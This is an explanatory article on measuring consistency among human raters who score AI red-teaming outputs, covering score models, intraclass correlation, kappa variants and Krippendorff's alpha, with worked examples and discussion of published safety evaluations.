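# Measuring whether human raters who grade AI outputs are consistent and interchangeable

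## What a panel's scores contain and what consistency means

Inter-rater consistency is the degree to which people score the same things alike. Statisticians have had measures of it since the first half of the twentieth century, and clinicians and examination boards use them to check pain ratings and essay marks. The same measures apply to AI safety testing. In red teaming, testers deliberately attack an AI model to see whether it will produce harmful outputs, and someone then decides how harmful each output is. An output can be a single response, a whole conversation or a plan. The people who score the same outputs form a panel, and testers usually summarize the verdicts as an attack success rate, the share of attempts whose output the judges consider harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found such rates in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers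 they reviewed, with people, programs or both as judges.

Panels of human raters are often small, and a different panel might have given different scores. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic described how experts developed catastrophic chemical or biological scenarios with the model's help, then rated its "uplift", meaning its contribution beyond textbooks and simple web searches, from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found the help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, which matches the description of level 3. A third gave it 0. If the first two did mean 3, the three scores average 2, but the average would have been 3 if the third expert had agreed with them. Instead of relying on an average, Anthropic pointed out that no expert had yet placed a model at level 4, that of a world-leading specialist. Replacing the dissenter with someone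 who agreed with the other two would not change that finding, but adding one expert who gave a 4 would. Outside reviewers, in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but objected that the decision leans too heavily on the subjective ratings of a small number of experts, only three of them for chemistry.

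Larger exercises have the same problem. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had three reviewers score each of 1,000 attacks that the attackers had already scored, and reported "poor to fair agreement on what constitutes a successful attack". In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, one author labelled all 1,040 responses in the human reference set, and the team acknowledges that other annotators could have labelled some differently. Most of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) still considered human judgment more trustworthy than automated evaluation, although the field has no standards for choosing annotators.

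### What goes into a score

A panel's scores form a table with one row for each output and one column for each rater. The usual statistical model treats every cell of the table as a sum of four parts. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set it out for clinical measurements; with letters that suit outputs and raters, it reads

*x*ᵢⱼ = μ + *o*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

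Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the score that rater *j* gives to output *i*, and μ is the overall mean. The output effect *o*ᵢ is how far output *i* is above or below the average output. The severity *s*ⱼ is how many points higher or lower rater *j* scores every output than colleagues do. The remainder *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever is left over. Suppose the overall mean is 3, one output is 2 points above the average output, and the rater tends to score half a point high. These parts add up to 5.5, so if the rater gives a 5, the remainder is −0.5.

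The remainder combines the rater's particular reaction to that one output (a chemist may find a recipe less alarming than colleagues do) with inattention and chance. Nobody can separate these if each rater scores each output only once. Severity is easier to isolate, but only if raters score some of the same outputs. Anthropic's chemistry experts did not, because each rated a scenario that he or she had developed with the model. The score of 0 may reflect a harsh expert, a weak scenario or a one-off reaction, and nobody can determine which from those three scores alone.

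Severity can change conclusions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed the scores that 15 trained raters had given to summaries of news articles, most of them machine-written. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently harsh. Once the analysis allowed for this, and for some raters' habit of keeping to the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback overtook the model that had led on raw averages. (A harsh judge of quality gives low scores and a harsh judge of harm gives high ones. The term *s*ⱼ covers both, with opposite signs.)

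The model also yields a definition of reliability. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean, so it measures how much they differ among themselves. Write σₒ² for the variance of the output effects, σₛ² for that of the severities and σₑ² for that of the remainders. Within a single rater's column, μ and that rater's severity are the same in every row, and only the output effect and the remainder make the scores vary. Single-rater reliability, written ρ, is the share of this variation that comes from the outputs:

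ρ = σₒ² / (σₒ² + σₑ²)

It runs from 0, where a rater's scores are all remainder, to 1, where every difference between two scores reflects a difference between two outputs. Under the model, ρ is also the correlation to expect between the columns of any two raters over many outputs, that is, the degree to which their scores rise and fall together. Liljequist and colleagues call this the consistency form of the coefficient. Their absolute-agreement form also counts differences in severity as error:

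ρ_A = σₒ² / (σₒ² + σₛ² + σₑ²)

*The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* reports two studies that show how much ρ_A and ρ can differ. Psychiatrists rated, as a percentage, how much capacity each patient retained for his or her last job. In the first study, the variance was 414 between patients, 263 between psychiatrists and 415 for the remainder, so ρ_A was 0.38 while ρ comes to 0.50. In the second, the figures were 495, 76 and 493, which give a ρ_A of 0.47 and the same ρ of 0.50. A single psychiatrist in the second study was therefore no better at telling patients apart, but the psychiatrists' average ratings were much closer together. The share of paired ratings within 25 percentage points of each other rose from 52% to 62%.

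Both coefficients depend on the outputs as well as on the raters. If the raters' remainders have a variance of 1 and the outputs range from harmless to appalling, with a variance of 4, then ρ is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same raters, with the same care, score a batch of nearly identical outputs with a variance of 0.25, ρ falls to 0.2. For this reason, *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* treats reliability as a characteristic of the population under study. The same effect appears in an AI evaluation, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), where a related coefficient for the average of several raters was 0.60 on a safety dimension and at least 0.80 on every other dimension. The safety coefficient was lower because nearly all the models scored close to the ceiling, which left little variance between them, and not because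 the raters disagreed.

### Agreement, predictability and interchangeability

People who ask whether a panel is consistent may want to know whether the raters give the same scores, whether one rater's scores can be predicted from the others', or whether one rater could replace another. These questions can have different answers for the same table of scores.

Agreement is how close raters' actual scores are on the same output. Subtracting one rater's score from another's cancels μ and the output effect, leaving only the two severities and the two remainders. Agreement in points therefore does not depend on how much the outputs differ, whereas ρ does. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, make the same distinction for health research, where reliability means the ability to distinguish between subjects and agreement means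 the degree to which scores are identical. They add that researchers often use the two words interchangeably. This confusion matters in practice. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* points out that the difference bears directly on which statistics a researcher should use.

Predictability is how well one rater's scores can be worked out from the others' after any constant shift or rescaling. Suppose that rater P gives three outputs the scores 1, 2 and 4, and rater Q gives them 3, 4 and 6. Adding 2 to P's scores gives Q's exactly, so predictability is perfect even though the two raters never give the same score. If a score of 3 or more counts as harmful, P reports an attack success rate of one in three and Q reports three in three. A tester who replaced P with Q because Q's scores are predictable from P's would triple the reported rate.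 To avoid this, the tester would have to know about the shift and subtract 2 from Q's scores.

A shift of that size matters in practice. Wan and colleagues took one set of a language model's judgments, on a scale of 1 to 5, and varied the minimum score that counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% with a cutoff of 5. Keeping the cutoff at 3 but using a judge who scores everything 2 points lower would have the same effect on the rate.

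Two raters are interchangeable if swapping one for the other leaves the scores, or the decision based on them, unchanged within a stated margin. This depends on how the scores will be used. Suppose rater P scores two outputs 2 and 3, and rater R scores them 3 and 2. With the cutoff at 3, both raters report that one of the two attacks succeeded, and their average scores are equal, so either rater will do for estimating the success rate from these outputs. But they disagree about which attack succeeded, so a developer deciding which output to investigate would pick a different one depending on the rater. Their scores for each output differ by only one point, which many people would call close agreement on a seven-point scale, but that closeness does not help the developer.

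If all the raters agreed on the score for every output, their scores would settle all three questions, at least for the outputs in the table. Real panels don't agree this completely, and a panel can come closer to this ideal on one question than on another.

### Validity

Raters on a panel can agree with one another and still be wrong, so agreement does not establish validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to attack success rates. They distinguish the judge, a person or program that decides in practice whether an attack succeeded, from the criterion the testers care about, such as an expert ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy. The judge stands in for the criterion, often poorly. The paper also describes a hypothetical definition under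 which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Raters who applied that rule would agree perfectly, their verdicts would predict one another's, and any of them could replace any other, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

Under the score model, the table cannot reveal an error that all the raters share. If they are all a point too harsh, μ is a point too low. If they all mark outputs down for technical vocabulary, the penalty becomes part of the output effects, and ρ counts it as a real difference between outputs, because "real" in the definition of ρ can only mean common to the raters.

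Such shared errors are plausible in red teaming. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), prompts with the same dangerous content but different surface wording received harm ratings up to 100 points apart, which suggests that the annotators were reacting to the wording. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their crowdworkers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge instructions for a bomb or a drug. If laypeople all find such instructions convincing, they will give very consistent scores, whether or not the instructions would work. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a parallel case in nursing homes, where independent raters gave similar scores that clustered at the lenient end, so their agreement may reflect a shared bias.

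Checking validity takes a reference standard from outside the panel, such as a laboratory result or a ruling by better-qualified judges. Without one, validity is often hard to assess, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes for image quality. Although good agreement doesn't establish that scores are valid, poor agreement can show that some are not. If two raters give the same output a 1 and a 5, and the scale has a single right answer for that output, at least one of them is wrong.

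### The ten-output example

The table below is invented and small enough to work through by hand. Four raters score ten outputs from 1 to 7 for how severe the harm would be, and a score of 3 or more counts as harmful. Raters A, B and C give each of the first eight outputs a 1 or a 2, in different patterns, and all three give outputs 9 and 10 a 5. Rater D always scores one point higher than C.

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D |
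|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

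## Collecting scores so that consistency can be measured

In the ten-output example, every rater scores every output and the table shows who gave which score. Testers who collect real scores have to plan for both, because they can't recover missing scores or rater names later. They also have to decide what counts as harmful, which answers the form allows, which outputs the panel scores, what the raters can see and when the raters may talk to one another.

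### The criterion of harm

The first step is to write down what counts as harmful, since raters who apply different criteria will disagree even when they are careful. Red-teaming papers often skip this step. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge model.

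To find out how much the choice of evaluator matters, the team applied eight automated evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 responses from two language models. One evaluator searched for refusal phrases, three were classifiers trained to recognize harmful text, and four prompted a language model to act as judge. All eight rejected 918 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human annotator had counted as successful. The attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator. One classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%, a difference that could be due to chance), while another rated it as less vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%). The human labels gave similar rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%.

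Some of these differences were errors. One classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from different ideas of harm, and people on a panel can differ in the same way. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether a model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. Bomb-making instructions that would not work meet the first condition but not the second, so raters who apply different conditions will disagree about them, however careful they are. Under the team's written criterion, the standard depended on the type of request. For weapons or hacking, steps towards the goal were enough even if they would not work, but fake news had to be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes did not count. The annotator wrote this criterion after labelling 520 practice responses and did not change it afterwards.

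Raters also need practice in applying a criterion. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) traces many wrong labels to two recurring mistakes by annotators. It also cites a meta-analysis in which agreement depended on the number of categories and the intensity of training. Raters should practice on outputs that the panel will not later score.

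### One answer or every defensible answer

Some outputs fit more than one answer even under a carefully written criterion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) compares two ways of asking about them. One is forced choice, where the rater must pick exactly one answer. The other is to have the rater mark every answer that could reasonably apply, which gives a response set. If the question is whether an output is harmful, the response set can be "yes" alone, "no" alone, or both.

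Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information. The table below shows two invented groups of raters judging the same output. Raters who find both answers defensible pick each one half the time.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is defensible | 40% | 25% |
| Only "no" is defensible | 60% | 45% |
| Both are defensible | 0% | 30% |
| Answer "yes" under forced choice | 40% | 40% |

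The forced answers are identical, but 40% of the first group and 55% of the second consider "yes" defensible. A developer who blocks every output that at least half the raters could reasonably call harmful would block this one based on the second group's views but not the first's. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters answer, forced answers alone are not enough to recover the response sets unless the form has a separate option for every possible set. Forced choice can also make a panel look less consistent than it is. Two raters who both find "yes" and "no" defensible have the same opinion of the output, but if each picks at random, they will give opposite answers half the time.

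The team tested the consequences by choosing among eight language models as judges for 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced human answers performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen with response sets. But the team simulated the human response sets because the existing data contained only forced answers, so the experiment does not show how often people find two answers defensible.

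For a yes-or-no question, the simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, gave its annotators the label "ambiguous" beside "safe", "unsafe" and "refusal", with definitions and examples. Without a definition, some raters would use such a label for outputs with two defensible readings and others for outputs they did not understand. A seven-point scale has 127 possible response sets, too many to list as options, so raters would have to mark every defensible score instead, which takes more effort. To reduce that effort, raters can give every output one score and also mark the response set for a small subset. In the simulations, collecting both for 100 outputs worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every output.

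### Choosing the outputs and sharing them out

The outputs should cover the whole range of severity. A random sample from a red-team exercise may consist mostly of refusals. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators rejected 88% of the responses, and agreement on these would have shown little about how the panel handles difficult cases. A narrow range also lowers ρ. *Why do reviewers disagree?* analyzed 134,000 grant reviews from four funders. At the funder where reviewers disagreed least about each application, the share of variance between applications was also the lowest, at 0.18.

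Testers can use a rough preliminary score, for example from an automated judge, to draw outputs from every level of severity. Such a sample will usually contain a larger share of harmful outputs than the exercise as a whole, so testers must estimate the attack success rate from a separate random sample or by weighting each level by its true frequency. The value of ρ will also hold only for the mixture of outputs that the testers chose.

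All raters should score the same outputs. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled its own 30 responses. Only three of the 15 possible pairings of annotators had outputs in common, so nobody could compare the severity of annotators from different pairs. The design suited its purpose of checking an automated judge that had labelled all 90 responses. With the same 180 judgments, all six annotators could have labelled one set of 30, which would have allowed all 15 comparisons but covered a third as many outputs. A compromise is to give everyone a common subset and divide up the rest. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that use software tools, had four annotators independently label a common set of 100 groups of related tasks. The more precision the testers need, the larger the common set must be.

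Each rater should score some outputs twice. A rater's lasting reaction to an output will show up again in the second score, but a slip usually won't, so repeats help to separate these two parts of the remainder. In *From Guidelines to Social Media*, a study of health videos, three researchers recoded ten randomly chosen videos within two weeks and almost always repeated their earlier codes. Raters who remember their first score may copy it, so testers should leave a gap and not announce which outputs are repeats. This check matters for the whole panel because a rater who often contradicts his or her own scores cannot agree closely with anyone else's.

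### What raters see and what testers record

Raters should not know which model produced an output. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared literary passages by humans and by AI. They chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when it was labeled as human-written. The effect may differ in size for ratings of harm, but if all the raters expected a certain model to be dangerous, their shared bias would look like agreement.

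Verdicts from colleagues or software can have the same effect. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), two native speakers per language scored responses independently, using guidelines and worked examples agreed in advance. For refusals, however, a program first flagged the likely cases, which the annotators then confirmed. The annotators agreed perfectly on refusals in every language, but both had started from the same flag, so this is weak evidence of how often they would have agreed without it. They disagreed on harmful content in 2.5% to 4.7% of cases, depending on the language.

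Every score needs a rater identifier, which can be a code rather than a name. If the table in the ten-output example listed only each output's four scores in ascending order, without identifying the raters, nobody could tell that rater D always scores one point higher than rater C. Testers should also keep the original scores, not just the harmful or harmless verdicts, because they may later want to move the cutoff. A skipped output should stay blank, since a zero or a middle score would look like a judgment.

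### First scores and discussion in the RAND study

Raters should submit their scores before they discuss the outputs, and testers should keep these first scores even if the raters later revise them. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe a study that followed the first half of this advice and shows why the second half matters. The research organization RAND published it in 2024. Fifteen teams each wrote a plan for a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some with the internet alone. (The models dated from summer 2023 and made no statistically significant difference, a result that is now of historical interest only.)

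Eight adjudicators, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged biological feasibility and the security experts judged operational feasibility, so RAND had two panels of four for measuring consistency. If a biologist gave a plan a 5 and a security expert gave it a 3, they did not disagree, because they were answering different questions.

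The adjudicators gave their first scores before a two-day meeting. At the meeting, the adjudicator who had given a plan its lowest score explained why, then the one who had given the highest score did the same, and the others added anything not yet mentioned. Everyone then gave a final score. This is a form of the Delphi method, in which experts judge, hear one another's reasons and judge again. RAND based its results on the final scores.

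Mouton and colleagues report that the adjudicators were "initially in general agreement on most of the cases", but give no agreement coefficient. Their tables show averages, not individual scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the adjudicators' scores were within one point of each other or within three. No plan scored in the top third of the scale, so the study does not show how well the adjudicators would have agreed about a dangerous plan.

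The researchers called the changes after discussion modest, but scores fell by more than 0.5 on average, while the plans written with and without a language model differed by only 0.22. An equal fall in every plan's scores would not affect comparisons between plans, but one plan, whose team had finished late, was never discussed and was scored by only two biologists and two security experts. It ranked first with a viability of 5.24, ahead of a plan with 5.11. Viability was the square root of the product of the two average feasibility scores, which for this plan were 5.50 and 5.00. If discussion had lowered each average by 0.5, the plan's viability would have been √(5.0 × 4.5), or about 4.74, and it would have ranked second. Its raters may also have been lenient, and one rater's leniency affects an average of two scores more than an average of four.

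It is unclear why the scores fell. The lowest scorer always spoke first and may have influenced the others to lower their scores, but a large experiment on peer review gives some reason to doubt this. In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion of 1,544 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They found no evidence that the choice affected the decision. But their reviewers exchanged anonymous messages online, whereas RAND's adjudicators met in person. The scores may instead have fallen because discussion brought out flaws that only one rater had noticed. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, reviewers rated studies independently and then conferred, and in 21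 of 27 cases their joint rating equalled the lowest of the first ratings. That would also happen if the most critical reviewer usually prevailed.

### Agreement after discussion

Agreement among scores given after discussion does not measure independent judgment. The formula for ρ assumes that different raters' remainders are unrelated, but discussion makes them related. A persuasive argument, correct or not, moves several scores in the same direction, and the formula counts that shared shift as part of the output effect. In the ten-output example, output 5 received the scores 1, 1, 2 and 3. After discussing it, the raters might all settle on 2. Another panel with the same first scores might be persuaded by its strictest member and settle on 3, which counts as harmful. Both panels would show perfect agreement, yet replacing one with the other would reverse the verdict.

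Research on peer review suggests that this happens in practice. In earlier studies that Stelmakh and colleagues summarize, discussion increased agreement within groups of reviewers, but two groups that separately discussed the same submission agreed with each other no more than before, and often less. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* similarly concludes from research on grant panels that discussion reduces disagreement without making the final score more reliable.

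Discussion is still useful for correcting mistakes. In an experiment described in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, agreement among people classifying published studies rose from 45% to 88% after they conferred. The raters corrected misreadings of the text but kept some of their real disagreements, which suggests that the rise was not just conformity. Raters who missed a paragraph or mistook a refusal for compliance should be able to change their scores. Discussing practice outputs can also reveal unclear criteria while there is still time to rewrite them.

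Mouton and colleagues suggest that future panels discuss only major discrepancies, and *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes such a procedure for AI safety. Annotators first scored the responses, software flagged large discrepancies, and people reviewed only those cases again. Testers can then base the safety result on the revised scores, but they should compute agreement from the first scores for all outputs, including those the panel later discussed.

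## Computing agreement among the raters

Testers can compute agreement from the raters' first scores in several ways, and the choice of measure can affect the result as much as the scores themselves. In the ten-output example, the coefficient for raters A and B is 0.38 by one standard formula, 0.72 or 0.91 by others, and 1 if only the verdict "harmful" or "harmless" counts. The formulas differ in what they count as a disagreement and in how they handle chance and severity.

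### Percent agreement

The simplest measure is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same score. A and B give identical scores to outputs 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10, so their percent agreement, written *p*ₒ, is 60%, as it is for A and C and for B and C. With three raters, "agreement" can also mean that all three give the same score, which happens only for outputs 1, 8, 9 and 10. One tester could therefore report 60% and another 40% from the same table, so testers should specify whether they are counting agreement between pairs or among all three raters.

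Percent agreement suits any kind of score and needs no explanation, but it ignores the size of a disagreement. Two raters who give a 1 and a 2 disagree as much, by this measure, as two who give a 1 and a 7. Some testers therefore count scores within one point of each other as agreement, which would give A, B and C 100% agreement.

Percent agreement also does not account for chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. One observer used 0 for eight items and the other for six. If both had assigned labels in these proportions without looking at the items, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of them on average, so their 60% is hardly better than chance. A and B also agree on 60%, but because they spread their scores over three values, they would agree on only 36% by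 chance.

### Cohen's kappa for two raters

A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts the agreement expected if raters scored without looking at the outputs. The best known is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960):

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Each rater gives each possible score to some share of the outputs. The chance agreement *p*ₑ is the product of the two raters' shares, summed over all the scores. A and B both give a 1 to 40% of the outputs, a 2 to 40% and a 5 to 20%, so chance agreement is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance. For Krippendorff's two observers, the same formula gives 0.09.

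The raters agree completely when their scores are converted to verdicts with a cutoff at 3. A, B and C all call the first eight outputs harmless and the last two harmful, so for every pair observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is 0.32 / 0.32 = 1. All their disagreements were between a 1 and a 2, which are both below the cutoff. These disagreements don't affect the attack success rate, but they matter to a tester who wants to know which of the eight milder outputs is worst.

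Rater D scores every output one point higher than C. They never give the same score, so observed agreement is 0. Chance agreement is 0.16 and kappa is −0.19, even though D's scores can be predicted exactly from C's. On verdicts, D calls six of the ten outputs harmful and C calls two harmful. They give the same verdict on six outputs, so observed agreement is 0.6. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, and kappa is 0.29.

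Kappa can be low even when nearly all the verdicts match, because *p*ₑ depends on how often the raters use each category. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1 for this reason.

### Weights for ordered scales

Plain kappa suits unordered categories, such as types of harm. It is too strict for a severity scale, because it counts any difference as a complete disagreement. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) therefore allows partial credit. Each combination of scores gets a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for a perfect match. The weighted *p*ₒ is the sum of the observed proportions, each multiplied by its weight, and the weighted *p*ₑ is the same sum using the proportions expected by chance. The formula for kappa stays the same.

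Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, give an example with 200 invented cases in three categories. Two raters agree on 70% of the cases, against 47.5% expected by chance, so plain kappa is 0.43. Weighted kappa can also give partial credit for disagreements, in this example 0.67 for confusing categories 2 and 3, 0.44 for confusing 1 and 3, and none for confusing 1 and 2. This raises observed agreement to 0.787 and chance agreement to 0.567, so weighted kappa is 0.51. The weights reflect how serious each confusion is, which the researcher has to decide, and do not follow the order of the category numbers.

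On numerical scales, researchers usually make the penalty for a disagreement proportional to either the difference in points (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). Weighted kappa is then 1 minus the average observed penalty divided by the average penalty expected by chance. A and B differ by one point on four of the ten outputs, so the average observed penalty is 0.4 with both weightings. If their scores were paired at random, the average difference would be 1.44 points and the average squared difference 4.32. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.72 with linear weights and 0.91 with quadratic weights. The quadratic value is higher because random pairing often matches a 1 with a 5, which gives a squared difference of 16, compared with 1 for a 1 and a 2.

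### Fleiss's kappa for several raters

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two particular raters. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended it to any fixed number of scores per output, which can come from different raters for each output. The tester calculates the share of rater pairs who agree on each output, then averages these shares across outputs to get *p*ₒ. The tester then pools all the scores, finds the share in each category, and sums the squares of these shares to get *p*ₑ.

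A, B and C all give the same score to four outputs. On each of the other six, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is (4 + 6 × ⅓) / 10 = 0.6. The scores' shares of the pooled ratings are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is again 0.36, and Fleiss's kappa is again 0.38. For verdicts, kappa is 1. If D replaces C, kappa falls to 0.09 for scores and 0.40 for verdicts.

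Because Fleiss's formula pools the raters' verdicts, it penalizes differences in severity more than Cohen's does. For the verdicts of C and D alone, Cohen's kappa is 0.29, but Fleiss's formula gives 0.17. D calls more outputs harmful than C does. Cohen's formula uses each rater's own rate, which gives a lower chance agreement than Fleiss's assumption that both share the same rate. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) lists several other extensions to more than two raters, so the word "kappa" alone does not identify the formula.

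### Fleiss's kappa in two red-teaming studies

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues described agreement among their raters as "poor to fair", based on Fleiss's kappa. The attacker and three reviewers rated the success of each attack on a language model from 0 to 4, and kappa across all four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the team counted a 3 or 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. The language models are long out of date, but the figures still show that kappa can change with how ratings are grouped and which raters are included.

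The unweighted coefficient of 0.32 does not account for the order of the scale. A disagreement between 3 and 4 lowers it as much as one between 0 and 4, so it does not show whether the raters' scores were close together or far apart. A weighted coefficient would have been more informative. The rise to 0.49 with two categories instead of five suggests that some disagreements were between scores on the same side of the cutoff. However, reducing the number of categories also changes chance agreement, so the rise does not measure how many of the disagreements were of this kind.

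The attacker is also a different kind of rater from the reviewers. Attackers knew what they had been trying to achieve and graded their own success, whereas reviewers read the finished transcript. The attacks came from a pool of 324 crowdworkers, so the "fourth rater" was not one person. Fleiss's formula permits this, but the resulting kappa combines agreement among reviewers with agreement between reviewers and attackers. A rough calculation separates the two. Four raters form six pairs, three of them between reviewers. If attackers and reviewers declared success about equally often, the kappa for all four is the average over the six pairs. With 0.55 among the reviewers and 0.49 overall, the pairs that include the attacker must average about 0.43.

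Even the 0.55 may not come from fully independent judgments. The reviewers shared a chat channel where they could ask questions and exchange examples, which may have brought their standards closer together.

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher Fleiss's kappa of 0.86. The study concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Three annotators independently labelled 100 responses as successful or not. Because these were yes-or-no labels, the closest counterpart to 0.86 in the older study is 0.55, not 0.32.

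The remaining gap may come from differences in what the raters were asked and how much they read. Huang and colleagues asked whether the response gave a complete, clear and on-topic answer to the malicious question. Ganguli and colleagues asked how far the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant "say something bad", which leaves much more to the rater's judgment. Their raters also read whole conversations, while Huang and colleagues' annotators judged only the last response in multi-turn exchanges.

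The mixture of outputs differed too, because Huang and colleagues had removed responses with refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Removing them probably did not inflate kappa. The error rates they report for automated judges imply that 73 of the 330 responses in their full dataset counted as successes. If the 100 checked responses had the same mixture, their kappa of 0.86 corresponds to about 95% agreement between pairs of annotators, and adding 100 refusals on which everyone agreed would have raised kappa only to 0.88.

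Huang and colleagues conclude that their criterion is objective and their labels are reliable. The coefficient is evidence that three people applied the criterion similarly, but not that a complete answer is dangerous.

### Krippendorff's alpha

A panel like that of Ganguli and colleagues needs a measure that handles several raters and an ordered scale at once. Krippendorff's alpha does both, and it also copes with missing scores. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

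α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

The observed disagreement *D*ₒ is the average distance between two scores for the same output. The expected disagreement *D*ₑ is the average distance between any two scores in the whole table, regardless of output or rater. Alpha is 0 when scores for the same output differ as much, on average, as scores across the whole table.

The tester chooses the distance function to suit the scale:

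- For nominal data, which have no order, the distance is 0 if the scores match and 1 if they do not.
- For interval data, where a step of one point means the same everywhere on the scale, it is the squared difference.
- For ordinal data, where only the order has meaning, it depends on how many scores in the table lie between the two values. The tester counts those scores, adds half of the scores at each of the two values themselves, and squares the result.
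- For ratio data, which have a true zero, it is the square of the difference divided by the sum.

For A, B and C with the interval distance, one rater is one point away from the other two on six of the ten outputs. On each of these six, two of the three pairs have a squared distance of 1 and the third matches, so the average is ⅔ and *D*ₒ is 6 × ⅔ / 10 = 0.4. The table holds 30 scores, made up of twelve 1s, twelve 2s and six 5s. These form 435 pairs, of which 144 have a squared distance of 1, 72 have a squared distance of 9, 72 have a squared distance of 16, and the rest match. *D*ₑ is therefore 1,944 / 435, or 4.47, and alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 4.47 = 0.91.

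Alpha is only 0.40 with the nominal distance and 0.57 with the ordinal distance. The ordinal figure is so much lower than the interval figure of 0.91 because nobody in the panel used a 3 or a 4. Before squaring, the ordinal distance is 12 between a 1 and a 2 but only 9 between a 2 and a 5, whereas the interval distance treats the second gap as three times the first. A tester who quotes 0.91 is therefore assuming that each step on the form's scale represents the same increase in harm, which the tester cannot confirm from the scores alone. The choice of distance does not always matter this much. For the four observers in Krippendorff's main example, alpha is 0.74 with the nominal distance, 0.82 with the ordinal, 0.85 with the interval and 0.80 with the ratio.

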